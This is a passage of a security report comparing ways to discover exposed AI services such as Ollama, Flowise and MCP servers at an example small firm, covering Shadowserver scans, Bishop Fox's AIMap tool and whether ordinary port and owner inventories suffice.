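The table leaves out the cloud account records, since they identify machines only:

| Program | Outside scan | Network and DNS logs | Code search | Check of employees' machines |
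|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama on machine A | Found | Clue | Missed | Missed |
| Vector database on machine A | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Open WebUI on machine B | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Flowise on machine B | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| LiteLLM on machine B | Missed | Clue | Found | Missed |
| MCP server on machine B | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Ollama on the laptop | Missed | Clue | Missed | Found |
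| Gradio demo on the laptop | Missed | Clue | Missed | Possibly found |
| Local MCP server on the laptop | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

None of the methods finds the private vector database, which contains six years of customs files. A log of traffic between the two cloud machines would show connections to it, but many small firms don't keep such a log. But the consultant knows from the account records that machine A exists, and can log in and list the programs running there. Asking the developer would be even quicker in a firm with 22 employees.

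Trent recommends combining the results from different sources instead of waiting for them to agree. At Pellow, no program appears in all four columns. To avoid counting a server twice, Trent identifies each remote MCP server by its web address and each local one by the command and package that start it. Each server's entry should also record its tools, how callers log in, who uses it, who owns it and whether the company approved it.

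Security teams most need to know who owns a server after a break-in, when somebody has to replace the keys. Riley reports that organisations take an average of 2.5 days to cancel or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys and similar secrets. This probably takes longer if the company first has to work out what the server was and who set it up.

### Help from outside

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet every day and sends free reports to the people responsible for the networks it scans. Each entry in its report on vulnerable web services, described in *CRITICAL* (2021), has a tag for the problem found. Recipients should install the update and also look for signs of a break-in. Some tags are based only on a version number or date, so they can be false alarms.

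Shadowserver recently added 15 AI attack frameworks to its daily scans. These are programs that use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, and they include Strix, the agent that a stranger tried to run on Zenity's decoy. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Security teams also use these programs to test their own systems. A company would want to know about an exposed copy on its network, whether its own testers left it open or an intruder installed it. But these scans don't look for ordinary AI services such as Ollama and Flowise.

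The results go into a report that, according to Shadowserver's *INFO* (2021), lists devices visible from the internet but does not assess whether they are vulnerable. The recipient therefore has to decide which entries matter.

A warning may also go to the wrong organisation. Pellow rents its two public addresses, so a warning might reach the hosting company, which would have to pass it on. Industrial control systems have the same problem. About 70% of the roughly 134,000 that Censys found exposed in early 2026 are on consumer and mobile networks, and Pogorelec notes that the registration records for those networks list the carrier rather than the system's operator. Warning the owner of an Ollama server on a home connection is likely to be just as difficult.

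Companies can also look for themselves with AIMap, a free, open-source tool from the security-testing company Bishop Fox. Bishop Fox's *Newsroom* dates its launch to 30 April 2026. According to Bishop Fox's *Introducing AIMap*, the tool works in three stages:

1. It searches Shodan for AI services.
2. It contacts each one to identify the software, check for a login and list any models, tools or system prompts it reveals.
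3. It gives each service a risk score from 0 to 10. A score above 7 usually means a dangerous combination, such as code execution without a login.

AIMap can also attack a service to test it. According to Help Net Security's *AIMap*, the user has to turn this on and confirm the target, and Bishop Fox restricts the tool to systems the user owns or has permission to test.

AIMap starts from Shodan's results, so it can miss any service that Shodan hasn't recorded or recognised. At Pellow it could find the public Ollama server and perhaps the MCP server. Flowise isn't on Bishop Fox's list of supported software, so AIMap might miss the workflow editor, which gives a stranger more power than Ollama does. Help Net Security reports that 91% of the nearly 2,000 services in a demonstration scan had no login. That figure covers only services the tool found, so it is weak evidence about AI services in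 general.

CISA's guidance also starts with finding out what outsiders can reach. Wiz goes further for AI and recommends that every tool, model and framework have an owner, monitoring and a security review, like any other production system.

### Whether ordinary asset management is enough

In Pentera's survey, 75% of security chiefs said they used existing controls to secure AI systems. This is reasonable because a team can close an unexplained port without knowing what service is running on it.

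Suppose Pellow had a rule that every public port needs a named owner and a reason. A monthly scan of all ports would find three open ports on its cloud machines besides remote login. The consultant would ask about each one and learn that only Flowise has to be public. Pellow could then close the other two, even if the consultant had never heard of Ollama or MCP. Security companies are adding AI checks to scanners that many organisations already own, as Tenable did with Nessus, so a team may need to update its scanner rather than buy a new product.

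The rule works less well for Flowise, which has a named owner and a good reason to be public, so its port would pass the review and stay open. Only someone who knew that Flowise serves its editor on the same port would see the danger. The rule also doesn't cover the share link on the laptop, which opens no port at Pellow. The firm could find the link in DNS logs or block Gradio's share servers, but someone would first have to know that such links exist.

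Existing practice also falls short for ordinary software. Pogorelec reports that Censys tracked four widely used business products, including Jenkins and Microsoft SharePoint Server, from January 2024 to May 2026. The share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less, probably because their owners had abandoned the machines. Organisations have had years to inventory these products, and scanners have long recognised them.

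The reply is therefore mostly right about public servers at known addresses, where a complete port scan and a named owner would catch most mistakes. For tunnels, laptops and programs that do more than their open port suggests, a team also needs some knowledge of AI software. A separate AI inventory would do little for a company that doesn't maintain its existing inventory, because someone would have to keep the new one up to date too.
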